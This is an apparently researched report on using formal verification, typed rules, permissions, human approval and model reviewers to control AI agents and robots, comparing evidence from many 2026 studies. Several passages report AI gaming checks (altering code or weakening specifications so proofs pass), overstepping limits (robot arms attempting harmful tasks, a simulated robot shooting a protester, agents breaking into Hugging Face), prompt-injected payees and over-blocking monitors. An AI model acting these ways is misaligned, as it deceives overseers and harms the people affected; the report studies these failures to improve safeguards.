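NVIDIA's OpenShell researchers published a note in August 2026 titled *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* There is little doubt that such actions need governing. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports tests by Robocurve, which measures what robots can do. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra controlled real arms and received dangerous instructions, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Excluding a task that involved stabbing a baby doll, they attempted 158 of 160 trials, and both refusals were Astra's. On the doll task, Fable refused all 20 times, while Astra never refused on safety grounds.

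Models differ just as much in simulation. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) put five models in charge of an armed delivery robot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs, while three of the five never shot anyone. Neither experiment included a formal check, but both show that an operator who relies on the model's own refusals may see the robot behave very differently after changing the model.

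An engineer can easily keep a robot from firing a gun by leaving "fire" off its list of actions. Keeping it from putting metal into a toaster is harder. The rule is short and clear, but the checker has to know that the object in the gripper is metal and that the slot belongs to a toaster. A vision model would normally supply both facts. If it mistakes a screwdriver for a wooden spoon, the rule will allow the action and the proof will still be valid, because both rely on what the vision model reported.

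Cognizant AI Lab's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) describes a system for rules of this harder kind. A learned model predicts the outcome of each action the robot is considering. Other software extracts the legally relevant facts from the prediction, and a logic program decides whether the outcome is permitted, prohibited or required. The system removes illegal actions from the plan before the robot moves.

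Its logic handles exceptions and conflicts between rules, which ordinary safety limits don't. A hospital robot might have to stay out of a ward unless a nurse has called it, and leave at once if it has entered by mistake. The lab reports that this legal reasoning substantially improved compliance in simulation. It also found two problems that matter more outside a simulator. The robot may misperceive its surroundings, and someone has to turn a legal judgement such as "don't obstruct the patient" into an exact physical limit, in this case a distance in centimetres.

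The first problem mostly did not arise for the household robot in the AgentSpec tests, because the simulator identified every object. ProbGuard's forecasts also depend on recognising the robot's state correctly. For real robots, formal checking best suits the traditional rules about speed, force and forbidden areas, because sensors measure the quantities in those rules directly.

### Traits of the stronger cases

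Access policies suit formal checks for reasons that have little to do with language models, and other use cases can be judged against them by the same criteria.

| | Access policies | Payments to known suppliers | General household robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of action | A handful, such as read, write and delete | A handful | Very many, in continuous space |
| Stability of the rules | Changes leave a record that software can compare | Limits and supplier lists change occasionally | Depends on the room and the people in it |
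| A question software can settle | Does the new policy allow anything the ceiling forbids? | Does this payment match an unpaid, approved invoice? | Only for measured limits such as speed |
| Cost of an error | A leak or lost data, often irreversible | Money that may not come back | From a broken cup to an injury |
| Reuse of the specification | Every request from every agent | Every payment | Limited, beyond basic physical limits |

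Reuse affects the engineering time per request more than any other trait does. If an engineer spends 40 hours writing and reviewing a rule, that is about 1.5 seconds per request when the rule covers 100,000 requests, but the full 40 hours when it covers a single business trip.

High stakes justify a formal check only if software can settle the question being checked. An injury is worse than a wrong payment, but a checker that can't tell a toaster from a letterbox won't prevent the injury. Narrowing the robot's job is often easier than building a checker that can. A warehouse robot that carries sealed boxes between marked shelves has few actions, fixed zones and limits that sensors can measure, so verifying it is more like verifying the payment service than verifying a robot that cooks.

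## Use cases: software written by agents

Code is easier to check than a robot's actions, and in some ways easier than a payment. Nobody has to run a program until a checker accepts it, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. One proof covers every input and stays valid until the code or specification changes.

The checker also works independently of the model. If a model invents a theorem or skips a step, the proof assistant rejects the proof. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a distinctive advantage of proofs over ordinary code. Rocq's final check relies on only a small amount of trusted software, according to *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025), so it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof.

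An agent can still get round the checker by changing what it checks. A Lean file can declare new axioms and then compile without proving the intended statement, so a tool described in *AXLE* (2026) rejects any axiom outside a short approved list. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a model that was supposed to add only proof hints but also changed the line "b := a+1" to "b := a", so any proof would have been about a different program. The paper's software strips out the hints and rejects the result unless the remaining code is identical to the original.

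### Proofs about the code and proofs about the agent

A proof about a program doesn't cover the actions of the agent that wrote it. A coding agent could write a correct payment function and, in the same session, delete a test database or copy a password into a public file. Preventing that takes a sandbox or a runtime monitor. Conversely, an agent can obey every rule about its tools and still write a function that pays the wrong amount. Lean4Agent also uses Lean, but it proves properties of an agent's workflow, not of the code the workflow produces.

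The difference remains once the code is in use. If an office agent calls a formally verified transfer function with the wrong payee, the function will work as specified and pay the wrong person.

### A transfer that also charges a stranger

Dafny is a programming language in which developers write conditions next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that they hold for every possible input. Suppose a bank asks a coding agent for a function that moves money between two accounts. The balances are in a numbered list, and "payer" and "payee" are positions in it.

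```
method Transfer(balance: array<int>, payer: int, payee: int, amount: int)
  requires 0 <= payer < balance.Length
  requires 0 <= payee < balance.Length
  requires payer != payee
  requires 0 < amount <= balance[payer]
  modifies balance
  ensures balance[payer] == old(balance[payer]) - amount
  ensures balance[payee] == old(balance[payee]) + amount
{
  balance[payer] := balance[payer] - amount;
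  balance[payee] := balance[payee] + amount;
}
```

The "requires" lines are preconditions and the "ensures" lines are postconditions. "Old" refers to the value before the call, and "modifies" lets the function change the list.

The payer starts with balance p and the payee with q. The first line of the body leaves the payer with p − amount. The second leaves the payee with q + amount and doesn't affect the payer, because the two accounts are different. Both postconditions therefore hold for any permitted values. Without the condition that the accounts differ, both lines could change the same account and leave its balance at p, so Dafny would reject the function. IntentLang's checker missed this case in IntentLang's own transfer example.

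Now suppose the agent adds three lines to the end of the body, perhaps copied from a program that charges fees:

```
  if payer != 0 && payee != 0 {
    balance[0] := balance[0] - 1;
  }
```

Dafny accepts this version as well. A transfer of 480 from account 1 to account 2 shows why.

| Account | Before | After | What the specification requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 49 | Nothing |
| 1, the payer | 500 | 20 | 500 − 480 = 20 |
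| 2, the payee | 20 | 500 | 20 + 480 = 500 |

The postconditions mention only the payer and the payee, and the "modifies" line allows changes anywhere in the list. A developer might add a rule that the total of all balances stays the same. That would catch this version, because the total falls from 570 to 569, but it would miss one that moved the missing 1 into a fourth account. The repair is a postcondition that covers every other account:

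```
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < balance.Length && k != payer && k != payee
    ==> balance[k] == old(balance[k])
```

This is a frame condition, like the one Meijer's file-deleting program needed. Dafny now rejects the version with the fee and still accepts the original two lines. The three postconditions imply the rule about the total, so that rule is no longer necessary.

### How well models write proofs

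Published scores are hard to compare because the tests leave different amounts of work to the model. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) supplies the program and its specification, and the model only adds hints. For a loop that adds up invoices, one such hint, called a loop invariant, might be that the total after i passes equals the sum of the first i invoices. The best score in the paper was 68%, which DafnyPro later raised to 86%.

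*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the agent AutoRocq on lemmas, here single statements that must be true for a C program to meet its specification. ProofCoder does the same job. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) also left the specification to the model. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) supplied the specifications for whole repositories, which are collections of program files that work together, and had agents write both the code and the proofs.

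| Test | Model | What it received | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyPro on DafnyBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A program and its specification | Dafny accepts the hints within ten attempts | 86% of 782 programs |
| AutoRocq | GPT-4.1 | One lemma from a C program | Rocq accepts the proof | 30.9% of lemmas |
| ProofCoder | GPT-6 Sol | One lemma, from the 200 with the most terms | Rocq accepts the proof | 60% of lemmas |
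| TrustedCode | Claude Sonnet 4 | A short Python function | A prover accepts the model's own translation and specification within ten attempts | 9 of 10 functions |
| Vero | GPT-5.5 | The specifications for a repository | Lean accepts a proof of every specification | 27 of 43 repositories |

Part of DafnyPro's gain came from outside the model. Eight general proof strategies written by an expert raised the score by about 10 percentage points, and repairing 70 test programs that didn't compile raised it by nearly four more.

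Better models and better agent design both helped with the C lemmas. AutoRocq proved 35% of Afonso and colleagues' 200 lemmas with GPT-4.1, and 47% when they reran it with GPT-6 Sol. ProofCoder, also using GPT-6 Sol, proved 60% at about half the cost.

One lemma shows where the difference arises. It concerns a loop that has checked every array element before position i, and the proof must also cover position i. Both agents identified position i as a separate case. The fact they needed was already available under a defined name. AutoRocq looked up the definition but never substituted it into the proof, and eventually used up its budget. ProofCoder made the substitution and finished the proof.

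ProofCoder writes down its reasoning before each edit and normally replaces only the part of the proof that failed. It proved 120 of 200 lemmas, but only 81 when the researchers made it start again after every error. An attempt cost about 8 cents on average, or 14 cents per lemma proved, not counting the work of writing the C program's specification. Nobody knows how many of the 200 lemmas are provable, so the 60% success rate may understate what the agent can do.

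Scores are higher on theorems from existing Rocq projects. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agent proved more than 90% of the sampled theorems, including those from a project published after the model's release. Claude Code with DeepSeek-v4-flash and Codex with GPT-5.4 did about as well, but at higher cost. People usually choose theorems for such projects because they expect them to be true, which may explain much of the gap between these scores and those on lemmas that software generates from C code.

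TrustedCode's nine successes are the weakest evidence in the table. Danial and Khan found that when the model couldn't prove a demanding postcondition, it used the simplest specification instead. In the binary search function, the model also replaced decimal numbers with integers before the prover accepted the result, so the proof doesn't show that the original Python function is correct. TrustedCode failed only on bubble sort, a standard exercise for beginners.

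### From single proofs to whole programs

A model can prove most individual specifications and still leave some programs only partly verified. In Vero, GPT-5.5 on a very high reasoning setting proved 87% of all specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight and was still writing proofs when the 90-minute limit expired. Ye and colleagues didn't test any GPT-6 model.

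The unproved specifications in a repository tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, so more attempts to prove each specification separately would probably have failed too. In the runs that completed a repository, the agents nearly always built a shared set of helper lemmas. Other agents proved about 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemma, but only about 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

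In a few repositories, agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. The new code met every specification because none required speed. Vero's example specification requires a newly created bank account to have a balance of zero. On its own, it would also accept a function that creates the account and empties every other one. For the repositories translated from Python, Vero ensured that several interacting specifications covered each function.

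Existing C code can take far more effort to verify. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes proofs about parts of liblzma, a data-compression library. Agents produced 22 theorems, which cover memory safety and some of what the code should compute. One function, lzma_decode, took 1,595 agent sessions. People controlled the specifications throughout. The work also exposed a case where the C language doesn't define what the program should do, a flaw that ordinary tests often miss.

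### What companies report

For 25 years, the trading firm Jane Street considered formal methods too expensive for nearly all its software. It cites as an example seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system), which took 25 person-years for 8,700 lines of C and needed about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

Jane Street is now building a formal-methods team. It argues that models make proofs easier to write, and that proofs are more useful now that people spend so much time checking agents' code. It also expects agents to solve harder problems when a prover gives them exact feedback, though it says models still need human guidance with complex proofs. These are a company's reasons for its own plans, published to attract recruits, and there are no results yet.

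Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Harmonic announced its AI agent, Aristotle, had fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. Large-number arithmetic suits this method well because mathematics defines the right answer. But this is Harmonic's account of its own product, and Fonseca doesn't say how much human help the agent needed or how many attempts failed.

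AdaCore's account concerns the effort of maintaining proofs, one of the main objections to them. A change to a program can invalidate a proof that took months to write. Tu and colleagues note that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are 100,000 lines long, eight times the length of the compiler. Proofs can also stop working when the code hasn't changed, because a new version of the prover searches differently.

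In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Quentin Ochem (2026) describes a set of memory operations that he had proved seven years earlier and that no longer passed with the latest prover. Ochem is the product chief of AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, a language for software whose failure would be dangerous. He expected the repair to take several days. An agent did it in about an hour with a few high-level hints, then simplified the proofs enough to cut the prover's time limit from 600 seconds to 120.

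Ochem is promoting his company's product, but he published the agent's changes, so other people can run the prover on them. The case was also favourable, because the code was already correct and the old proof contained most of the reasoning the agent needed. When a change is meant to alter what the program does, somebody has to revise the specification before an agent can repair the proof. In the liblzma project, people approved revisions to the specification and agents updated the proofs to match.

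### The bug beneath a verified zlib

Zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. A group of ten agents wrote and proved a version in Lean, called lean-zip. One of its main theorems covers all data d smaller than one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

This theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned the data unchanged, so lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

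kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so as not to reveal that the code had proofs, and had a Claude agent attack it with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere.

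The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is the largest such number, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large to represent and wraps round to 23. The program then has 23 bytes of space but can write far more, overwriting other data. A crafted ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the bug.

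The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, for which nobody had written any theorems. The reader used the size stated in the file without checking it, tried to reserve several exabytes of memory, and crashed.

The evidence supports the author's favourable conclusion about the verified code. Both bugs were outside what the proofs covered, and a repair to the runtime would protect every Lean program. Still, a customer runs the whole program, including the parts without proofs. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what users still have to trust after a Lean proof includes the specification, the tools that translate code into Lean, any axioms and, if they run the program, Lean's runtime. In a passage that Fonseca quotes, Cedar's developers say they didn't run compiled Lean code in production partly because they worried that a bug in Lean's compiler could cause security problems.

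A team should therefore keep fuzzing verified software. The proofs make fuzzing more productive because testers can concentrate on the parts that no theorem covers, such as the runtime and the file readers.

### Software that nobody has specified

Most programs have no specification that a prover could use. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives an example. Vendetect, a tool that detects plagiarised code, crashed for one developer. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust memory, and rewrote it. The tool then stopped crashing but no longer produced any output.

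The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as the same. The function was never at fault because its inputs limited it to calling itself a few times, but Claude either missed this limit or didn't rely on it. Vendetect's ordinary tests caught the faulty rewrite, so this case is evidence that proofs were unavailable, but not that they were necessary.

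Even an existing program may not show what its author wanted. Trail of Bits asked three models to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote "return n + 1". Adding 1 to the largest whole number the variable can hold has no defined result in C, but the Python version returns a larger number. Newer versions of the models have since come out, but even a better model couldn't tell from the code what the author expected in that case. The firm, which sells security services, recommends formal verification and verified building blocks as part of the remedy.

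One reply is to use the old program as the specification for a faster one. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, asked agents to speed up a function f by writing a replacement f′ and proving

∀x: f(x) = f′(x)

The agents produced faster, proven replacements for 156 of 189 functions. In one case, an agent used a table of stored results to replace a search that repeated the same work. The median function ran about 12% faster, and a few very large gains raised the average.

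The researchers also tried this on 17 applications originally written in C, C++, Go or Rust. Agents first translated the programs into Lean, then wrote 92 proven replacements, which made the applications faster in 47 of 51 scenarios, with an average gain of 12% over all 51. But the researchers checked the translations by testing, so the proofs don't cover the step from the original program to Lean. Like Google's comparison of old and new policies, the method also depends on the old version being right.

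For new software, it is more practical to specify only the parts that matter, as Lahiri's range of specifications, from tests to full descriptions, suggests. A shop could skip formally describing its web pages and still prove that its transfer function does not change other accounts.

### Types and compiler errors

An ordinary type checker proves much less than Dafny, but programmers don't have to write any proofs for it. In the transfer example, it would reject a name where the amount should be. It wouldn't catch the fee. It also wouldn't catch an agent that swapped the account number and the amount, because both are whole numbers. Declaring separate types for account numbers and money would catch the swap every time and takes only a few extra lines.

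Engineers disagree about how much types help coding agents. Jane Street reports that its agents benefit greatly from types that rule out a whole class of bugs, such as data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once without coordinating. Armin Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types* (2025) reports more mixed results with TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. His agents worked well as long as they could ignore type errors, but they performed worse when he added the type check.

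Ronacher attributes this to the agents getting the program running first and checking the types only afterwards. They then filled their context (the text a model can process at once) with attempts to fix the type errors. Checking after every edit used even more context. Complicated types made the problem worse because the models didn't understand them and guessed. He had the best results with Go, a language with simple types and a compiler that rejects any program that breaks them.

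Both accounts come from experience rather than controlled experiments, and they concern different outcomes. An agent may take longer to finish a program with type checks and still produce one with fewer bugs. Ronacher's tests also date from August 2025, and newer models may cope better. For new code, the type constraints that Mündler and colleagues tested prevented many compilation errors, but few additional programs passed their tests.

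The form of the feedback also matters. When a proof fails, RAIN gives the model the facts and goals at that point, along with errors from later parts of the proof, whereas Rocq's usual message covers only the first error. Compared with general coding agents, this made little difference to how many theorems it proved, but it reduced costs by 17% in one comparison and 49% in another. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent using Rocq finished a verified interpreter for 47 processor instructions in 30 minutes, while a matching attempt in Dafny ran out of time. The paper attributes this partly to Dafny's solver, which often timed out without indicating what to repair. One program isn't enough to show which language suits agents better, but the explanation is consistent with Ronacher's experience of error messages that his agents couldn't interpret.

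Fonseca favours liquid types, which fall between ordinary types and full proofs. A programmer attaches a condition to a type, such as "an amount greater than zero" or "a file that is still open", and an SMT solver checks it automatically, so nobody has to write a proof. A program that reads a file after closing it fails the check. Fonseca concedes that avoiding proof-writing matters less now that models write proofs so well and companies subsidise the use of those models, but he expects it to matter again if prices rise.

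## Testing whether the added checks beat simpler measures

A company that wants its agents to make fewer mistakes can spend money on better tests, tighter permissions, more human approval or a newer model. A typed or formally verified layer is worth adding only if it improves on these measures, but most studies compare it with no protection.

### What the 38 reviewed studies support

Dantas and colleagues give the most systematic account of the evidence. In May 2026 they searched six databases for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying or enforcing what agents do. They found 71 separate records, rejected 24 on title and abstract and nine after reading the full text, and kept 38. Six of the 38 are background works that make no claim about verification. Of the other 32, the reviewers rated 12 at high risk of bias, 14 at moderate risk and six at low risk.

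The field's main claims were graded using an adapted version of GRADE, a method from medical research. The levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: poor study methods, conflicting results, test settings unlike real use, and imprecise evidence, such as a single study.

| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | One benchmark, 16 agents | Moderate |
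| Models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time | At least four studies | Moderate |
| Models write correct PDDL planning problems 24.8% to 34.2% of the time | One benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
| Checks on workflow graphs find structural defects in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
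| A probabilistic monitor can warn up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms | One study, two domains | Very Low |
| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | One study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | One study | Very Low |
| Models complete 86% of Dafny proofs | One study | Very Low |

The seven claims rated Very Low each dropped three levels, for methods, test settings and imprecision. The rating means that further studies would probably produce a substantially different figure, not that a claim is false. The 60% claim dropped one level because it rests on a single study, and the claim about temporal logic dropped one because results conflict.

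Neither claim rated Moderate shows that checking helps. The 60% claim describes how unsafe agents were on a 2024 benchmark, and the other concerns whether formulas are well formed, not whether they mean the right thing. The claim that enforcement lowers the safe success rate is stronger than its study supports, because that rate was already close to zero without a verifier. The grading is also lenient. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, and from that starting point the two Moderate ratings would both be Low.

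Dantas and colleagues report weaknesses in their review. One reviewer did all the original screening, and the team didn't keep his decisions on individual records. In September 2026, three of the authors repeated the search and screened the 37 records it returned. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the new search found only 13 of the review's 38 studies, along with 11 eligible ones that the review had missed. All three authors also rejected three of the review's studies, which are among the four cited for the claim about temporal logic.

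Of the six enforcement systems in the review's comparison, only AgentSpec had a reported figure in milliseconds for the delay it adds, and none of the 38 studies measured how enforcement affects the time a whole task takes.

### Rival measures on the same payment

This table uses the payment to Harlow Plumbing to illustrate where the simpler measures overlap with a typed rule. Its entries come from reasoning about the example, not from an experiment.

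| Measure | Amount ten times too high | Wrong Harlow invoice | Money moved out of payroll | Payee planted in the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Find it if the agent makes the mistake in a test | Find it if a test has two similar invoices | Find it if a test leaves the account short | Find attacks the testers thought of |
| Narrow permissions | Stop amounts above a cap | Miss it | Prevent it if the agent can't reach payroll | Prevent it if the agent can pay only known suppliers |
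| Owner's approval | Works if she checks the amount | Works if the request names the job | Works if she reads the request | Works if she notices the new account |
| Second model as reviewer | Works if it compares the invoice | May misread the request the same way | Works if it knows the agent's authority | May follow the planted text too |
| Retries | Help if something detects the error | Usually repeat it | Help only if something blocks the transfer | Leave the planted text in place |
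| Typed record with rules | Stops it if the amount must match the invoice | Misses it unless the owner sees the record | Stops it | Stops it if the payee must come from the supplier list |

A stronger model makes all four failures rarer but doesn't rule any of them out. Narrow permissions and typed rules stop much the same things, because a list of approved suppliers works equally well whether the bank or the agent's own software enforces it. Only the owner has a good chance of noticing the wrong invoice.

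These studies include few direct comparisons of the added checks with tests and none with sandboxes. The closest comparison with tests is the AgentProof experiment, in which a search of the workflow found a defect that random runs missed. Sandboxes are already common in coding agents. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex limits what an agent can reach and asks for approval when it needs more, while Claude Code intercepts each action and adds a sandbox as a further layer. The paper doesn't measure the effect of these settings.

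### A stronger model, narrower tools and a few lines of code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University report the most useful head-to-head results in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They gave agents their rules in the prompt, then ran the same tasks with ordinary code that rejected any tool call that broke a rule.

| Tasks and model | Protection | Runs that broke an enforceable rule | Tasks completed |
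|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | Rules in the prompt | 52% | 36% |
| Airline, GPT-4o | Rules also in code | 0% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Rules in the prompt | 20% | 68% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | Rules also in code | 0% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | Rules in the prompt | 21% | 59% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | Rules also in code | 0% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | Two general web tools | 39% | 64% |
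| Medical records, GPT-5 | Eight narrow tools | 23% | 59% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | Narrow tools and rules in code | 0% | 67% |

On the airline tasks, upgrading the model did more for task completion, while adding the checks prevented more violations. Replacing general tools with narrow ones also reduced violations, but 23% of runs still broke a rule.

The zero violation counts follow from the design, because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The gains in task completion are more informative, but only the in-car gain and the medical gain over narrow tools alone are statistically significant. GPT-5's improvement on the 50 airline tasks was one extra task. Still, there is no sign that the checks made the agents less useful.

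Hong and colleagues also examined what kind of check each rule needed. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules in the three benchmarks, and 88 of those needed only simple checks. A typical one confirms that the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. The other five needed temporal logic or tracking of where data came from. This is good evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but it suggests that most of the benefit is available without formal methods.

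The proportion may be lower elsewhere. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 security and safety benchmarks and found only seven with rules exact enough to check. They had language models write the medical rules. Their study appeared in April 2026, before the search by Dantas and colleagues, but isn't among the 38 studies.

*LEANGUARD*, whose monitor applies rules written in Lean, reports a smaller benefit on a similar benchmark. Five Qwen models each attempted 278 customer-service tasks. Without the monitor, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, spread across 28 of 1,390 runs (about 2%). With the monitor, they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the monitor and 70.9% when the monitor explained each refusal, a difference that could be due to chance. Success fell to 68.9% when the monitor gave no reason for refusing, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

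The monitor blocked 1,702 calls across its two sets of runs, far more than the 33 harmful calls. Many came from telecoms agents trying to use tools that belong to the customer's own device, and many repeated calls the monitor had already refused. A vendor's count of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of the harm its product prevents.

The same paper shows that very narrow permissions can stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. On a second benchmark, a policy that let agents read data but not change it cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required changing data. Success on ordinary telecoms tasks, few of which required changes, was unaffected.

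Larger models weren't consistently safer on this benchmark. Direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% of the time against one about eleven times its size, probably because the larger model was better at carrying out any instruction, including an attacker's. The attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time against the largest model, which was from a newer release.

Neither paper compares a formally verified monitor with ordinary code that applies the same rules. That comparison would show what the proof adds.

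The evidence for types without such rules is weaker. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave one locally run model the same tools with either a prose description or a schema. The schema reduced malformed calls but not well-formed calls that were wrong. The agent completed no tasks in any condition, so the pilot can't show whether schemas help with tasks the agent can complete.

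### People and models as reviewers

The closest thing to a direct comparison of written rules and human approval is a user experiment in which the written rules did worse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved actions individually, used an automatic mode, or wrote a permission policy in advance. Among the first 94 participants, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval and 19 points less than the automatic mode. Only 16 of those people wrote policies, so the estimates are imprecise. Rules written and tested by specialists might also have done better than the participants' own.

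Individual approval was also unreliable, as participants approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between reviewers on whether 125 agent actions were risky (kappa of 0.52). It also shows that sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some, because tired reviewers stop reading.

Real use shows signs of the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*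 (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity consider approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Using a second model as the reviewer avoids fatigue, but the model makes mistakes that a larger one may not fix. In *VeriCUA* (2026), models judged whether agents had completed tasks on a computer screen. Agreement with the correct verdict was between 68% and 70% for both a small model and GPT-5.4. Training a small model to look for evidence raised agreement to 74%. Review quality also depends on the task. In *Veritas* (2026), checks written by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.69 for agreement with the true outcome on software repairs and 0.28 on command-line tasks.

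*LEANGUARD* audited 88 runs in which a model acting as judge reported a violation that the monitor had allowed. In some, the judge was wrong because it had ignored reliable records. For instance, it objected to switching on roaming for phone lines that were abroad, which the policy permits.

A company could still use a second model to check rules that code can't enforce, such as a ban on unsupported medical advice, but this check probably won't account for most of an agent's reliability. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) breaks down the performance of one company's agent and finds that the verification step contributed little by itself, though its position in the process mattered.

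### Retries, and written reasons in place of proofs

A system that rejects bad output usually gives the model another attempt, so improvement from retrying can be mistaken for a benefit of the check. The gain from retrying alone may be small. In a test of code generation, *ExecuGraph* (2026) reports that allowing two retries raised the pass rate from 73.3% to 76.7%, a gain of one task if the test had 30, as it appears to. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) compares six ways of getting structured output from a model. With retries allowed, the weaker ones used up to 2.2 calls per task and still produced lower-quality output than the stronger ones, which succeeded on the first call.

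In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (2026), Niko Matsakis, a programmer at Amazon, proposes something between a test and a proof. He has a coding agent write an evidence file for each requirement. The file lists the functions and tests the agent relied on and explains in English why they satisfy the requirement. An automatic check confirms that the file exists and that its list is accurate. If one of those functions later changes, the check fails until the agent has reconsidered its explanation.

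For the office agent's software, the requirement might be that no payment goes out before the owner approves it. The file would list the payment function and the test that tries to pay without approval. No program checks whether the explanation is right, so a persuasive but wrong explanation would pass. Matsakis expects that, as models improve, later agents will reread the files and find such mistakes.

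The method can cover requirements that Lean can't express, such as displaying a warning prominently. But Matsakis doesn't report how many errors it catches. The files also concern code an agent has already written, so they can't stop a running agent from taking an action.

### Two answers on whether agents need formal methods

Satya Nitta, chief executive of the start-up Emergence, argues that the added checks beat simpler measures. He told Verdict's Shivam Mishra that no amount of model-level guardrails will keep agents predictable over time, and that software must limit their actions "with mathematical certainty". Nitta has a commercial interest in this view because Emergence develops a "neuroformal" approach that combines language models with formal methods.

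The study Nitta cites supports part of his argument. Emergence ran simulated societies of agents with the same rules, roles and tools but different underlying models, and the societies turned out very differently. This suggests that a written rule doesn't produce the same behaviour in every model. But the experiment didn't vary the safeguards, so it can't show that formal methods would have prevented the bad outcomes. Nitta's own advice to companies starts with limited tools, clear permissions, monitoring and human oversight.

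Sceptics reply that better models and ordinary engineering will be enough. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, by the technology chief of the software company Diagrid, makes the engineering part of that case but doesn't discuss proofs. If an agent fails at step nine of ten, it should resume there from a saved checkpoint instead of repeating the first eight steps. The agent should have access only to the data its task requires, and a verifiable identity that ties each action to whoever took it. If an attacker takes control of one component, the system should cut off its access at once. These measures limit damage from errors that no specification anticipated, though the article offers no measurements.

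Dantas and colleagues cite two multi-agent systems for disaster response and wildfire monitoring as evidence that well-engineered systems currently rely on engineering safeguards and testing rather than formal proofs. However, the developers didn't compare these systems with formally verified versions.

The evidence from 2026 weighs against relying on the model alone. GPT-5 broke enforceable airline rules in at least a fifth of runs, although the rules were in its prompt. Frontier agents have also exceeded their authorised scope outside such tests, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newer models may behave better, and GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's own test. But a test can't easily establish that a failure is very rare. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

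Most of the checks that worked for Hong and colleagues were ordinary ones, of a kind programmers have written for decades. Neither they nor *LEANGUARD* tested a model as capable as Astra. So the results support Nitta's view that limits belong outside the model, but not his view that they generally need mathematical certainty.

### A fair trial

A trial that could settle more of this would need five features.

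1. Both groups use the same model, tools and tasks, with the typed layer on in one group and off in the other, and the runs take place in random order. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes a pilot that ran every baseline task first and then every task with the added safeguards, using different build settings. It acknowledges that the safeguards may not explain all of the difference in running time.
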